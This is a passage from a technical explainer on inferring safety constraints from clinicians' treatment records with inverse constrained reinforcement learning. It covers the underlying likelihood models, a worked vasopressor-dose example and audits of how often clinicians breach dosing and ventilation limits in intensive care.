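# Learning safety constraints from clinicians' behaviour, and what happens when the behaviour is not safe

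## How constraints are inferred from expert behaviour, and what is assumed about the expert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Intensive care seems well suited to it because clinicians adjust drugs and machines many times during a patient's stay, the result may only become clear days later, and hospitals keep detailed records. Researchers have trained such policies for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), mechanical ventilation, and sedation and anaesthesia.

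But a reward covers only what its designers put into it, and a policy that scores well can still recommend dangerous treatment. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, measured this for vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure in septic shock. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doses above 0.5 count as high, and clinical studies associate doses above 0.75 with increased mortality (partly, no doubt, because the sickest patients get the most drug). Physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of their recorded decisions, compared with 7.44% for a policy trained on reward alone. The difference was larger for abrupt changes, with the dose moving by more than 0.75 between two time points in 2.45% of the physicians' decisions and 21.00% of the policy's.

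Fang and colleagues argue that the obvious fix, a single cap on the dose, ignores how much each patient can tolerate. They plot patients with the same recorded state whose physicians chose different doses after looking at the history. A rule that accounted for these differences would have to consider the patient's past and present condition together, and nobody has such a rule in mathematical form. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) aims to infer the limits from clinicians' behaviour instead. The demonstrator is the person or policy whose decisions the method learns from, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one patient's stay.

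### The constrained decision problem

At each time step $t$ the patient is in a state $s_t$ (blood pressure, lactate, age and so on) and the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, for instance a dose. Two numbers follow. The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ scores how well treatment is going, and the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ scores how unacceptable that action was in that state. The policy should collect as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays below a bound $\kappa$:

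$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \kappa .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. When the cost function $c$ is given, this is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. ICRL instead starts with the reward and a set of trajectories, and looks for a cost function under which the best policy would behave as the demonstrator did.

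When costs are never negative and $\kappa=0$, the constraint is hard, and the policy may never take an action that carries any cost. A bound above zero makes the constraint soft. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a limit of three units of energy. As a hard constraint, the limit applies to every trajectory; as a soft one, it applies to the average, so individual trajectories may exceed it. Soft constraints suit settings where chance plays a part, because a policy can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero there. However, they also permit a very costly event in a few patients if it is rare enough for the average to stay under the bound, which a clinician might object to.

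*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) takes a middle way by limiting the probability of landing in a bad state at the next step. Setting the limit to 0 forbids every action that could lead there, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

### The inference loop

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the reward favours the shorter route, across the lower bridge. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, but the simulator in which the policy trains has no lion, so the policy heads for the lower bridge. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge and earns less reward. The method infers from this lost reward that something rules out the lower bridge, but it does not identify the reason.

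In general the loop goes like this:

1. Find a policy that earns high reward under the constraints inferred so far (at the start, none).
2. Run it and compare its trajectories with the demonstrator's.
3. Raise the cost of what the policy does and the demonstrator does not.
4. Repeat until the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid where the reward favours short paths to illustrate how constraints are inferred. The first policy goes directly to the goal, but the demonstrator went around, so the region the demonstrator avoided becomes forbidden. The second policy takes the next-shortest path, which the demonstrator also avoided, so that is forbidden too. This repeats until only the demonstrator's detour is left.

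Most versions make this precise with a probability model that Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took over from earlier work on learning rewards. Call the forbidden set of state-action pairs $C$, and write $r(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The model gives each trajectory the probability

$$p(\tau \mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)\,d\tau ,$$

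where $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. Trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely, and forbidden ones are impossible. For $N$ independent demonstrations the likelihood is the product of $N$ such terms, and the inferred constraint is the $C$ that makes the product largest.

If a single demonstration violates $C$, its term is zero, so the whole product is zero and $C$ is ruled out. The remaining candidates all have the same numerators, since the reward is fixed. Only $Z_C$ differs. It shrinks as $C$ removes more high-reward trajectories, which makes the product larger. The best constraint therefore forbids as much as possible of what a reward-seeking demonstrator would probably have done, while allowing every actual demonstration. With three possible doses, one can do the calculation by hand.

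Checking state-action pairs one by one is hopeless when doses and vital signs vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the yes-or-no indicator with a neural network $\phi_\theta(s,a)$, with parameters $\theta$, whose output lies between 0 and 1. That output is the feasibility of the action in that state, and the cost is $1-\phi_\theta$. A trajectory's feasibility $\phi_\theta(\tau)$ is the product over its steps. The average log-likelihood becomes

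$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\phi_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The reward term does not contain $\theta$, so it drops out of the derivative. The derivative of the integral's logarithm turns into an average over the trajectories of the current constrained policy $\pi_\theta$, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

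The average over demonstrations raises the feasibility of state-action pairs the demonstrator visited, while the average over the policy's own trajectories lowers it for pairs the policy visits. Because $\log\phi_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum over steps, the net effect on each pair is proportional to how much more often the demonstrator visited it than the policy did. The calculation does not include the demonstrator's reasons for avoiding a pair. When the visits match, the two effects cancel and learning stops. They also cancel unhelpfully midway through training, when the policy already resembles the demonstrator in places and the network is trained to both raise and lower the feasibility of the same pairs. Gaurav and colleagues address this by giving less weight to policy trajectories that already look like demonstrations.

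In the neural version, one bad demonstration no longer reduces the likelihood to zero, but it still raises the estimated feasibility of the bad action. The effect is stronger the more often the demonstrator repeats the action.

The formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, and Anwar and colleagues do too. Treatments given to patients have uncertain outcomes. McPherson and colleagues give a version for uncertain outcomes, in which each decision depends only on what has already happened. This version still immediately rules out any constraint that would exclude a demonstration.

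### How nearly optimal the demonstrator is

When the parameter $\beta$ is zero, the demonstrator picks among the permitted trajectories at random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. If two permitted trajectories differ in reward by $\Delta$, the better one is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely. The absence of a rewarding action from the records is therefore strong evidence of a prohibition when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small the demonstrator may have omitted the action by chance.

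Only the product $\beta r$ appears in the formula, and Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ by including it in the scale of the reward. A researcher who doubles every reward therefore doubles $\beta$ and the competence credited to the clinicians, perhaps without noticing.

The model also assumes that the demonstrator's errors are scattered, with those that lose more reward occurring less often. By contrast, a hospital protocol that keeps every patient on a low dose shifts all the trajectories in the same direction, so no value of $\beta$ describes it well.

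### Why the reward is given, and why the smallest constraint wins

Behaviour alone does not show whether someone is obeying a limit or following a preference. Someone who never takes the motorway may be banned from it or may dislike it. Gaurav and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both. ICRL methods mostly avoid this problem by fixing the reward in advance. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and the first half is usually easy to write down. That seems fair for a robot that has to walk forwards, but less so for a clinician. If the written reward counts only survival, but the clinician also cared about sparing the patient discomfort, the method will infer a safety limit from the clinician's restraint.

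One could instead learn a single reward that includes penalties for the avoided actions. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why this works poorly when the rewards change. A short path earns 10 and a detour earns 9, but the demonstrator always takes the detour. A penalty of 2 on the short path explains this choice, since it lowers the path's value to 8. If the detour's reward then drops to 7, the policy takes the short path that the demonstrator avoided, whereas a learned constraint would still forbid it.

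Anwar and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on simulated robots. They first inferred a constraint from a four-legged robot that had to keep out of the area behind a line. Their method, ICRL, and an imitation-learning comparison did equally well on that robot. They then transferred the inferred constraints to a simple point-like robot with a different task and to a copy of the four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the robots that used the ICRL constraint reached the demonstrator's level of performance. The constraints from the comparison methods forbade too much. Robots trained with them broke no limits but earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. The demonstrators in these tests obeyed the true constraint by construction.

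This approach always risks forbidding too much. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can serve as the constraint, the likelihood is always highest for the set that forbids everything absent from the demonstrations, which amounts to telling the learner to copy the demonstrator. They instead start with an empty set and add one simple prohibition at a time (a single state, action or feature), choosing the one that rules out the largest share of the behaviour expected from a reward-seeking demonstrator. They stop when another prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories. After $i$ steps, this greedy procedure is guaranteed to have ruled out at least a fraction $1-(1-1/i)^i$ of what the best possible set of $i$ prohibitions would, and this fraction never falls below about 63%. Anwar and colleagues get a similar effect in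 the neural setting with a penalty that pushes feasibility towards 1 unless the data support a lower value.

The tests show the effect of preferring small constraints. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three cells outside the obstacle as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a real prohibition on one diagonal move, because that move led away from the goal and nobody would have made it anyway. The method therefore finds a danger only where the reward gives a reason to go near it. This is harmless while the reward stays the same, but the hope is to reuse constraints on new tasks, where the overlooked move might become attractive.

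### The safety assumption and the optimality assumption

Everything so far rests on two premises about the demonstrator, and they can fail separately.

The safety assumption is that the demonstrations satisfy the true constraint. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and may otherwise infer a less restrictive one. They list this requirement as a drawback and suggest relaxing it for data without labels of success or failure. Hospital records generally fit that description. Gaurav and colleagues partly relax the requirement by using soft constraints, which allow some violations as long as the average is safe.

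The optimality assumption is that the demonstrator earned as much reward as the true constraint allows, apart from noise governed by $\beta$. Without this assumption, the fact that a demonstrator could have earned more reward but did not does not imply that a constraint prevented it. A demonstrator who passes up reward out of caution, habit or ignorance produces the same behaviour as one who faces a real constraint.

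| Demonstrator | A clinician who... | Effect on the inferred constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and optimal | gives as much drug as helps the patient and stays within what the patient can bear | The inference works as designed, given enough records |
| Safe but suboptimal | stops well short of the limit out of habit | Harmless and useful doses look forbidden |
| Effective but unsafe | reaches the target blood pressure quickly with doses that damage organs | Harmful doses look acceptable |
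| Neither | underdoses some patients and overdoses others | Both errors occur, in different patients |

The effective but unsafe clinician is the difficult case, because violating the true constraint can yield more reward than is possible while respecting it. If the reward is based on blood pressure, this clinician looks like the best in the hospital, and filtering the records for high reward would select for violations.

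Real datasets mix all four. Liu and colleagues report that the shares of expert, constraint-violating and safe-but-suboptimal trajectories in a dataset strongly affect how well ICRL methods perform when they learn from stored data, and they list reliable inference from such mixtures as an open problem. It is also hard to tell from the records which kind of clinician produced them. The 2.27% of physicians' decisions above 0.75, for example, break the safety assumption if 0.75 is the true limit for everyone. But Fang and colleagues note that the lethal dose varies with the patient's condition, so some of those decisions may have been within the patient's own limit, and counting them would require already knowing the constraint.

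### Learning and evaluating from records alone

The loop as described requires running the current policy to see what it does. With a simulated robot, this takes computer time. With patients, it would mean trying out doses to discover which are unacceptable, so medical work relies on offline learning, which uses only a fixed set of records. The method then needs a substitute for the policy's own trajectories. Fang and colleagues, whose Constraint Transformer infers limits from intensive-care records, train a generative model of how patients respond and use it to generate the violating trajectories. Liu and colleagues describe another approach, which penalises the policy for straying from the states and actions in the data. Either way, the method can assess only state-action pairs that have support, meaning they occur often enough in the records to say anything about them. An action missing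 from the records may be dangerous, or the clinicians may have overlooked it. Offline learning adds a third possibility, that the patients for whom the action would have made sense never came through that hospital.

Evaluation runs into the same wall. Nobody can put a new policy in charge of patients simply to count the survivors, so researchers turn to off-policy evaluation: they estimate how the new policy $\pi$ would have performed from records made under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$. Weighted importance sampling does this by giving more weight to the stays in which the clinicians happened to act as the new policy would. Stay $i$, with total discounted reward $G_i$, gets the weight $w_i$, and the estimate is a weighted average:

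$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients adds a little bias but greatly reduces the estimate's variance. The variance can still be very high. If a stay contains 20 decisions and the new policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to choose the recorded action each time, that stay gets a weight of about a million. A handful of patients can then determine the result. Analysts also have to estimate $\pi_b$ from the same records, because clinicians don't record the probability of choosing a dose.

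The doubly robust estimator adds a model to steady things. One first fits a function $\hat Q(s,a)$ that predicts the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and averages it over the new policy's choices to get $\hat V(s)$. Then, working backwards from the end of each stay, one corrects the prediction with what really happened:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma \hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

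The estimate is the average over patients at the first time step. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either the reward model or the estimate of the clinicians' policy is correct. Both estimators need the recorded state to include everything that guided the clinicians' choices and also affected the outcome. If a doctor gave more of a drug because the patient looked worse than the recorded data showed, the estimate is confounded by severity, and strong treatment appears to cause deaths because the patients who received it were already more likely to die. Both estimators also need the new policy to overlap with common practice. If a policy departs from what clinicians usually do, few recorded stays match it, so it is hard to show from the records that the departure was an improvement.

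## A three-dose example: one set of records, two opposite errors

Suppose a clinician chooses a low, medium or high dose of vasopressor once for each patient, and all the patients look the same in the records. The written reward is 0 for the low dose, 1 for the medium dose and 2 for the high dose. These made-up numbers are simple enough that we can solve the inference by hand, so the only open question is why the clinicians hold back from the high dose.

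Everyone agrees that the low and medium doses are acceptable, so their feasibility is 1, and the method only has to learn the feasibility $f$ of the high dose. In the usual probability model with $\beta=1$, each dose gets a weight equal to its feasibility times the exponential of its reward. The weights are $1$, $e$ and $fe^2$, with $e\approx 2.718$, so the model predicts the high dose with probability

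$$p(\text{high})=\frac{f e^{2}}{1+e+f e^{2}} .$$

Let $q$ be the fraction of patients who actually got the high dose. The likelihood is greatest when the predicted share equals the recorded one. Setting $p(\text{high})=q$ and solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{q\,(1+e)}{(1-q)\,e^{2}}\approx 0.503\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If nothing restricted the high dose ($f=1$), the model would expect it in 66.5% of cases. Any smaller share looks like restraint and lowers $f$. Above 66.5% the formula exceeds 1, and $f$ simply stays at 1. For a general $\beta$, the factor $(1+e)/e^2$ becomes $(1+e^{\beta})/e^{2\beta}$, which gives these values of $f$:

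| Share of high doses | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27% | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 66.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

(The 2.27% is the share of physicians' recorded decisions above 0.75 micrograms in Fang and colleagues' data.)

### A missed constraint or an invented one

Take $\beta=1$ and a share of 20%, so the learned feasibility is 0.13 and the learned cost is 0.87.

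The high dose may damage organs, in which case nobody should get it. The true cost is then 1, the clinicians made a mistake with one patient in five, and the method under-constrains because those mistakes make the dose look more acceptable than it is. Or the high dose may be safe and work best, as the reward implies, and the clinicians may avoid it because they trained somewhere that never used it. The true cost is then 0, and the method over-constrains because it treats a habit as a safety limit.

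The records are the same under both stories, so the likelihood and $f$ are too. Ten times as many patients would give a more precise estimate of $q$ but wouldn't favour either story. The split between low and medium doses doesn't distinguish them either. Under the model, the medium dose is given $e^{\beta}$ times as often as the low one, so the split can be used to estimate $\beta$, but neither a prohibition on the high dose nor a habit of avoiding it changes that ratio.

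The size of each error depends on how often the clinicians gave the dose. For a dose given 2.27% of the time, the learned cost is 0.99, which is close to correct if the dose is dangerous but close to the maximum error if it is safe. For a dose given 50% of the time, the error is about half the maximum, whether the dose is dangerous or safe.

How the error affects patients also depends on the bound $\kappa$ on expected cost. If $\kappa=0.1$, a reward-seeking policy can give the high dose to a fraction $0.1/(1-f)$ of patients. That is 10% with the true cost of a dangerous dose, but 20% with the cost learned from clinicians who gave it to half their patients. If $\kappa=0$, any positive cost rules out the dose. The clinicians' mistakes then do no harm if the dose is dangerous, but if it is safe, no patient gets the better treatment.

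The table also shows how much $f$ depends on $\beta$. With random choices ($\beta=0$), the model predicts the high dose in only a third of cases, so a share of 20% is a mild shortfall and gives $f=0.5$. At $\beta=2$, the same records give $f=0.04$. The graded likelihood that Liu and colleagues present also puts a weight on the logarithm of feasibility, which amounts to raising $f$ to a power. With a weight of 2, the 20% share gives $f=0.35$ instead of 0.13.

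One response is to err deliberately on the strict side. The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It can also detect when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level. A rough equivalent in the dose example is to replace $q$ with a 95% lower bound. This lowers $f$ from 0.13 to about 0.08 with 100 patients, but only to 0.12 with 10,000. The extra strictness compensates for scarce data, so it shrinks as data accumulate. It does not correct for clinicians who keep giving a dangerous dose, and if the dose is safe, it makes the error slightly worse.

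### What a single violation does

In the original yes-or-no version of the inference, one violation outweighs any amount of evidence for a prohibition. Suppose the high dose is dangerous and the records cover 1,000 patients. Without a prohibition, the model gives the high dose a probability of 66.5%. A prohibition shifts that probability to the other two doses, which makes each low or medium dose in the records about three times as likely. After 999 such records, the evidence for a prohibition is overwhelming. But if the thousandth patient got the high dose, the likelihood of the prohibition is zero and the method infers that nothing is forbidden, even though the model without a prohibition predicts about 665 high doses and the records contain one.

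With graded feasibility, the same records give $f\approx0.0005$, which is close to the truth. Each further violation raises the figure a little.

The soft constraints of Gaurav and colleagues also weaken gradually, but only after a threshold. Their method raises the cost of what the current policies do as far as it can while keeping the clinicians' average cost within a bound. Suppose the bound is 0.1 and costs run from 0 to 1. The high dose can keep its full cost of 1 if clinicians gave it to no more than 10% of patients. At 20%, its cost can be at most 0.5, and at 50%, at most 0.2.

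### Constraints that make any demonstrator look optimal

With a cost of 0.5 on the high dose and a bound of 0.1 on the average cost, the best policy gives the high dose to 20% of patients and the medium dose to the rest. If the clinicians did exactly that, they look optimal under this constraint, whether the high dose was dangerous or they were too cautious.

In discussing their method's limitations, Gaurav and colleagues hypothesise that this happens in general, and that suboptimal demonstrations would lead the method to learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal. Their convergence proof makes the hypothesis quite plausible. The theorem states that, in an idealised version of the method, the final policy generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator. It assumes that rewards are non-negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other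 policy earns exactly the demonstrator's expected reward. The proof never uses the true constraint, so it does not require the demonstrator to be optimal under that constraint.

The key step of the proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator's average cost equals the bound. Any policy that gets more reward than the demonstrator then exceeds the bound. In the dose example, clinicians who give 20% high and 80% medium doses get an average reward of 1.2, and the scaled costs of the three doses are 0, 0.083 and 0.167. Giving everyone the high dose has a cost of 0.167, which exceeds the bound. This "safety constraint" only forbids getting more reward than the clinicians do. The actual algorithm need not find this cost function, but one like it exists for every demonstrator, however poor.

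Random noise seems less harmful than a consistent habit. Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction. With a 10% chance of slipping, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the demonstrations covered more of the grid. With a 50% chance, the error rose back to 0.08. But the environment caused these slips, and the demonstrator was still trying to do as well as possible.

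### Treating a better result as evidence of danger

Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, build the optimality assumption into their method, ICSDICE. It uses stored data to look for "superior distributions", patterns of states and actions that some policy could produce and that earn more reward than the demonstrator, and infers the constraint from them. Liu and colleagues explain that every superior distribution must include at least one state-action pair that breaks the constraint, so the method should give a positive cost to at least one such pair that the demonstrations do not contain.

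The argument is valid if the demonstrator is optimal. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the set of policies that satisfy the true constraint. An optimal demonstrator $\pi_E$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}}J(\pi).$$

If some policy has $J(\pi)>J(\pi_E)$, it earns more than the maximum over all safe policies, so it cannot be one of them.

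If the demonstrator is safe but earns $\delta$ less than that maximum, every safe policy that earns more than $J(\pi_E)$, up to $J(\pi_E)+\delta$, counts as a violation. If the high dose is safe in the example, the best policy is always to give it, which earns 2. The clinicians earn 1.2, so this policy counts as a violation.

An unsafe demonstrator causes the opposite problem. If the high dose is dangerous, the best safe policy always gives the medium dose and earns 1. The clinicians earn 1.2 by breaking the limit for one patient in five. A policy that breaks it for one in ten earns 1.1, which is less than the clinicians earn, so the method doesn't mark it as unsafe. The argument is right that policies earning more than 1.2 break the limit, but the method has to blame a state-action pair that is absent from the demonstrations, and the demonstrations already contain all the pairs that matter.

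### Counterfactual KKT

ICSDICE also needs a second dataset of behaviour that may violate the constraint, which is hard to collect safely. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace it with imagined behaviour. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that hold at the best point within a constraint (under some technical assumptions). Roughly, if a small change would still increase the reward, a constraint must be ruling it out. Suppose a higher dose would earn more reward, but the clinician stops at 0.3 micrograms. The conditions then imply a limit at 0.3, even if the clinician stopped there out of habit.

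The method works like this:

1. Fit a neural network to the demonstrations that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Penalise a candidate constraint if the demonstrations fail an approximate version of the conditions under it, or if it marks a demonstrated state as unsafe.
3. Take stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, add random noise to the actions, and use the network to predict what would have happened.
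4. Keep the altered stretches that earn more than the original, counting an estimate of the reward still to come, and train the constraint to mark them as unsafe.

Counting later reward matters because a reckless change could look good for 24 steps and end in a state with poor prospects. Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered stretch that beats the demonstrator must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, one could follow it, continue as well as the constraint allows, and end up with a safe trajectory better than the demonstrator's, which is impossible if the demonstrator was optimal. The proof requires exact predictions and a globally optimal demonstrator, but the method assumes only local optimality, meaning that no small safe change would earn more. A larger change could then be both safe and better. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the proof's conditions to hold exactly in practice.

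They therefore checked the selected stretches against the true constraints of five simulated robots. For each robot, at least 92% of the stretches contained a real violation, and for three robots all of them did. That is reassuring, but they compared these rates with those in a separate dataset of suboptimal behaviour, not with those in the altered stretches that the rule discarded. Some of the accuracy may come from the noise alone, since heavy noise can push a robot over a limit whether or not it earns more reward.

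The assumption helps quite a lot when it holds. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 safe steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. On all five robots, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints broke the true limits less often than those trained with ICSDICE's, by between 34.6% and 96.8%. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, and reward was about 10% lower. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE (1 is a perfect match). However, the maze test fixed the learned area at 15% of the map for every method, so it measures whether the constraint is in the right place, not whether it forbids too much or too little.

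Zhang and colleagues do measure that in a separate test on the robots, which counts how many steps in the suboptimal dataset each learned constraint would allow. Training on the imagined violations alone produced a constraint that allowed no steps on any robot. Training on the optimality conditions alone allowed too many on four of the five robots. The full method came much closer to the true constraint but still allowed fewer steps than it did on all five. On a one-legged hopping robot, it allowed 24% of steps when the true figure was 45%. The full method therefore tends to over-constrain even with demonstrators chosen to suit it. Counting violations would not reveal over-constraining. Under the constraint that allowed no steps, one running robot broke no limits but earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method.

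A simpler experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing a less than optimal demonstrator. The constraint is known to be a line that the robot must not go behind, and only the line's position has to be learned. The true position is −3.0. The optimality conditions gave −2.98 from a single trajectory of the running robot. They gave −2.05 for the four-legged robot, an error that forbids almost a full unit of safe ground. Zhang and colleagues note that this robot's demonstrations fit the optimality conditions less well. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and extra suboptimal data, put the line at −1.23 for the running robot, which is too strict, and at −3.99 for the four-legged one, which is too lenient.

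## Intensive-care records: how often clinicians breach safety limits

In those robot experiments, the researchers ensured that the demonstrators were safe. Nobody can ensure this for clinicians, and their breaches can be counted only after someone has defined a limit. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined limits for sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They did so to audit the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, and they counted the clinicians' own breaches for comparison.

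The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

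### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Experts do not agree on safe dosing in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues used clinical opinion and the literature to define four situations in which a patient is probably getting too low or too high a dose. The definitions use two pressures, both measured in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds.

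| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Decision points at risk | Clinicians made that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
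| D | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Overall, clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. (The counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, but a misprint seems at least as likely.)

The 2.2% figure is low mainly because few patients were in a condition where these hazards could arise, so it makes the safety assumption look truer than it is. Constraint inference depends on what clinicians do once a patient is in that condition. Contrary to the safety assumption, clinicians left patients with low arterial pressure untreated more often than not, so a method that learns from what clinicians avoid is unlikely to forbid this. The records do support the assumption for hazard B, which clinicians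 avoided 97.5% of the time, and the method would probably infer that limit correctly.

The AI Clinician chose hazardous actions 20,079 times, about 6.5% less often than the clinicians. It did better on hazards A, B and D across a range of blood-pressure thresholds, while the difference on C was not statistically significant. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every decision point as independent although each patient contributes many. The comparison also uses the conditions that patients reached under their doctors' care, and the conditions they would have reached under the AI Clinician are unknown. Festor and colleagues did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions.

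Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for every recorded decision that met one of the four definitions. The retrained version chose hazardous actions 18,929 times, 12% less often than the clinicians. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to treat the low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians, which the researchers considered a small loss for more safety. Part of the fall is automatic, since the new reward includes penalties that the old one did not.

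Even with the penalty, the retrained system made 88% as many hazardous choices as the clinicians. One likely reason is that each of the 750 states groups together patients with somewhat different blood pressures, so the system cannot identify exactly which patients are at risk. A larger expected reward can also outweigh a penalty. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards.

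### Breath size on the ventilator

Mechanical ventilation has a firmer limit. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the lungs stiffen and fill with fluid, and large breaths injure them further. Guidelines recommend a tidal volume (the size of each breath) of 4 to 8 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight. Clinicians calculate predicted weight from height and sex because gaining weight does not enlarge the lungs.

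The LUNG SAFE study observed practice in 459 intensive-care units in 50 countries over four weeks in the winter of 2014. *Epidemiology, Patterns of Care, and Mortality* (Bellani, Laffey and colleagues, 2016) reports that fewer than two-thirds of the study's patients with ARDS received tidal volumes of 8 mL/kg or less. *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation among adults* (Huehn, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 798 patients treated in a surgical unit in Aachen between 2013 and 2023. The median man had 76.1% of his measurements within 8 mL/kg, compared with only 55.3% for the median woman. The study found no sign that this gap narrowed over the eleven years.

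These breach rates are much higher than the 2.2% in sepsis, even though trial evidence has supported the limit for more than two decades. But a breach can come from a mistake, a habit, a defensible difference of opinion or a faulty record, and each affects a learned constraint differently.

### Mistakes and habits

LUNG SAFE gives some evidence of plain error. Clinicians recognised only 51.3% of mild ARDS cases and 78.5% of severe ones, and a doctor who has missed the diagnosis has no reason to apply the limit. In the sepsis audit, hazard B was more likely with sicker patients. Festor and colleagues suggest that these patients may have needed a high dose at first and then stayed on it by mistake after their blood pressure recovered.

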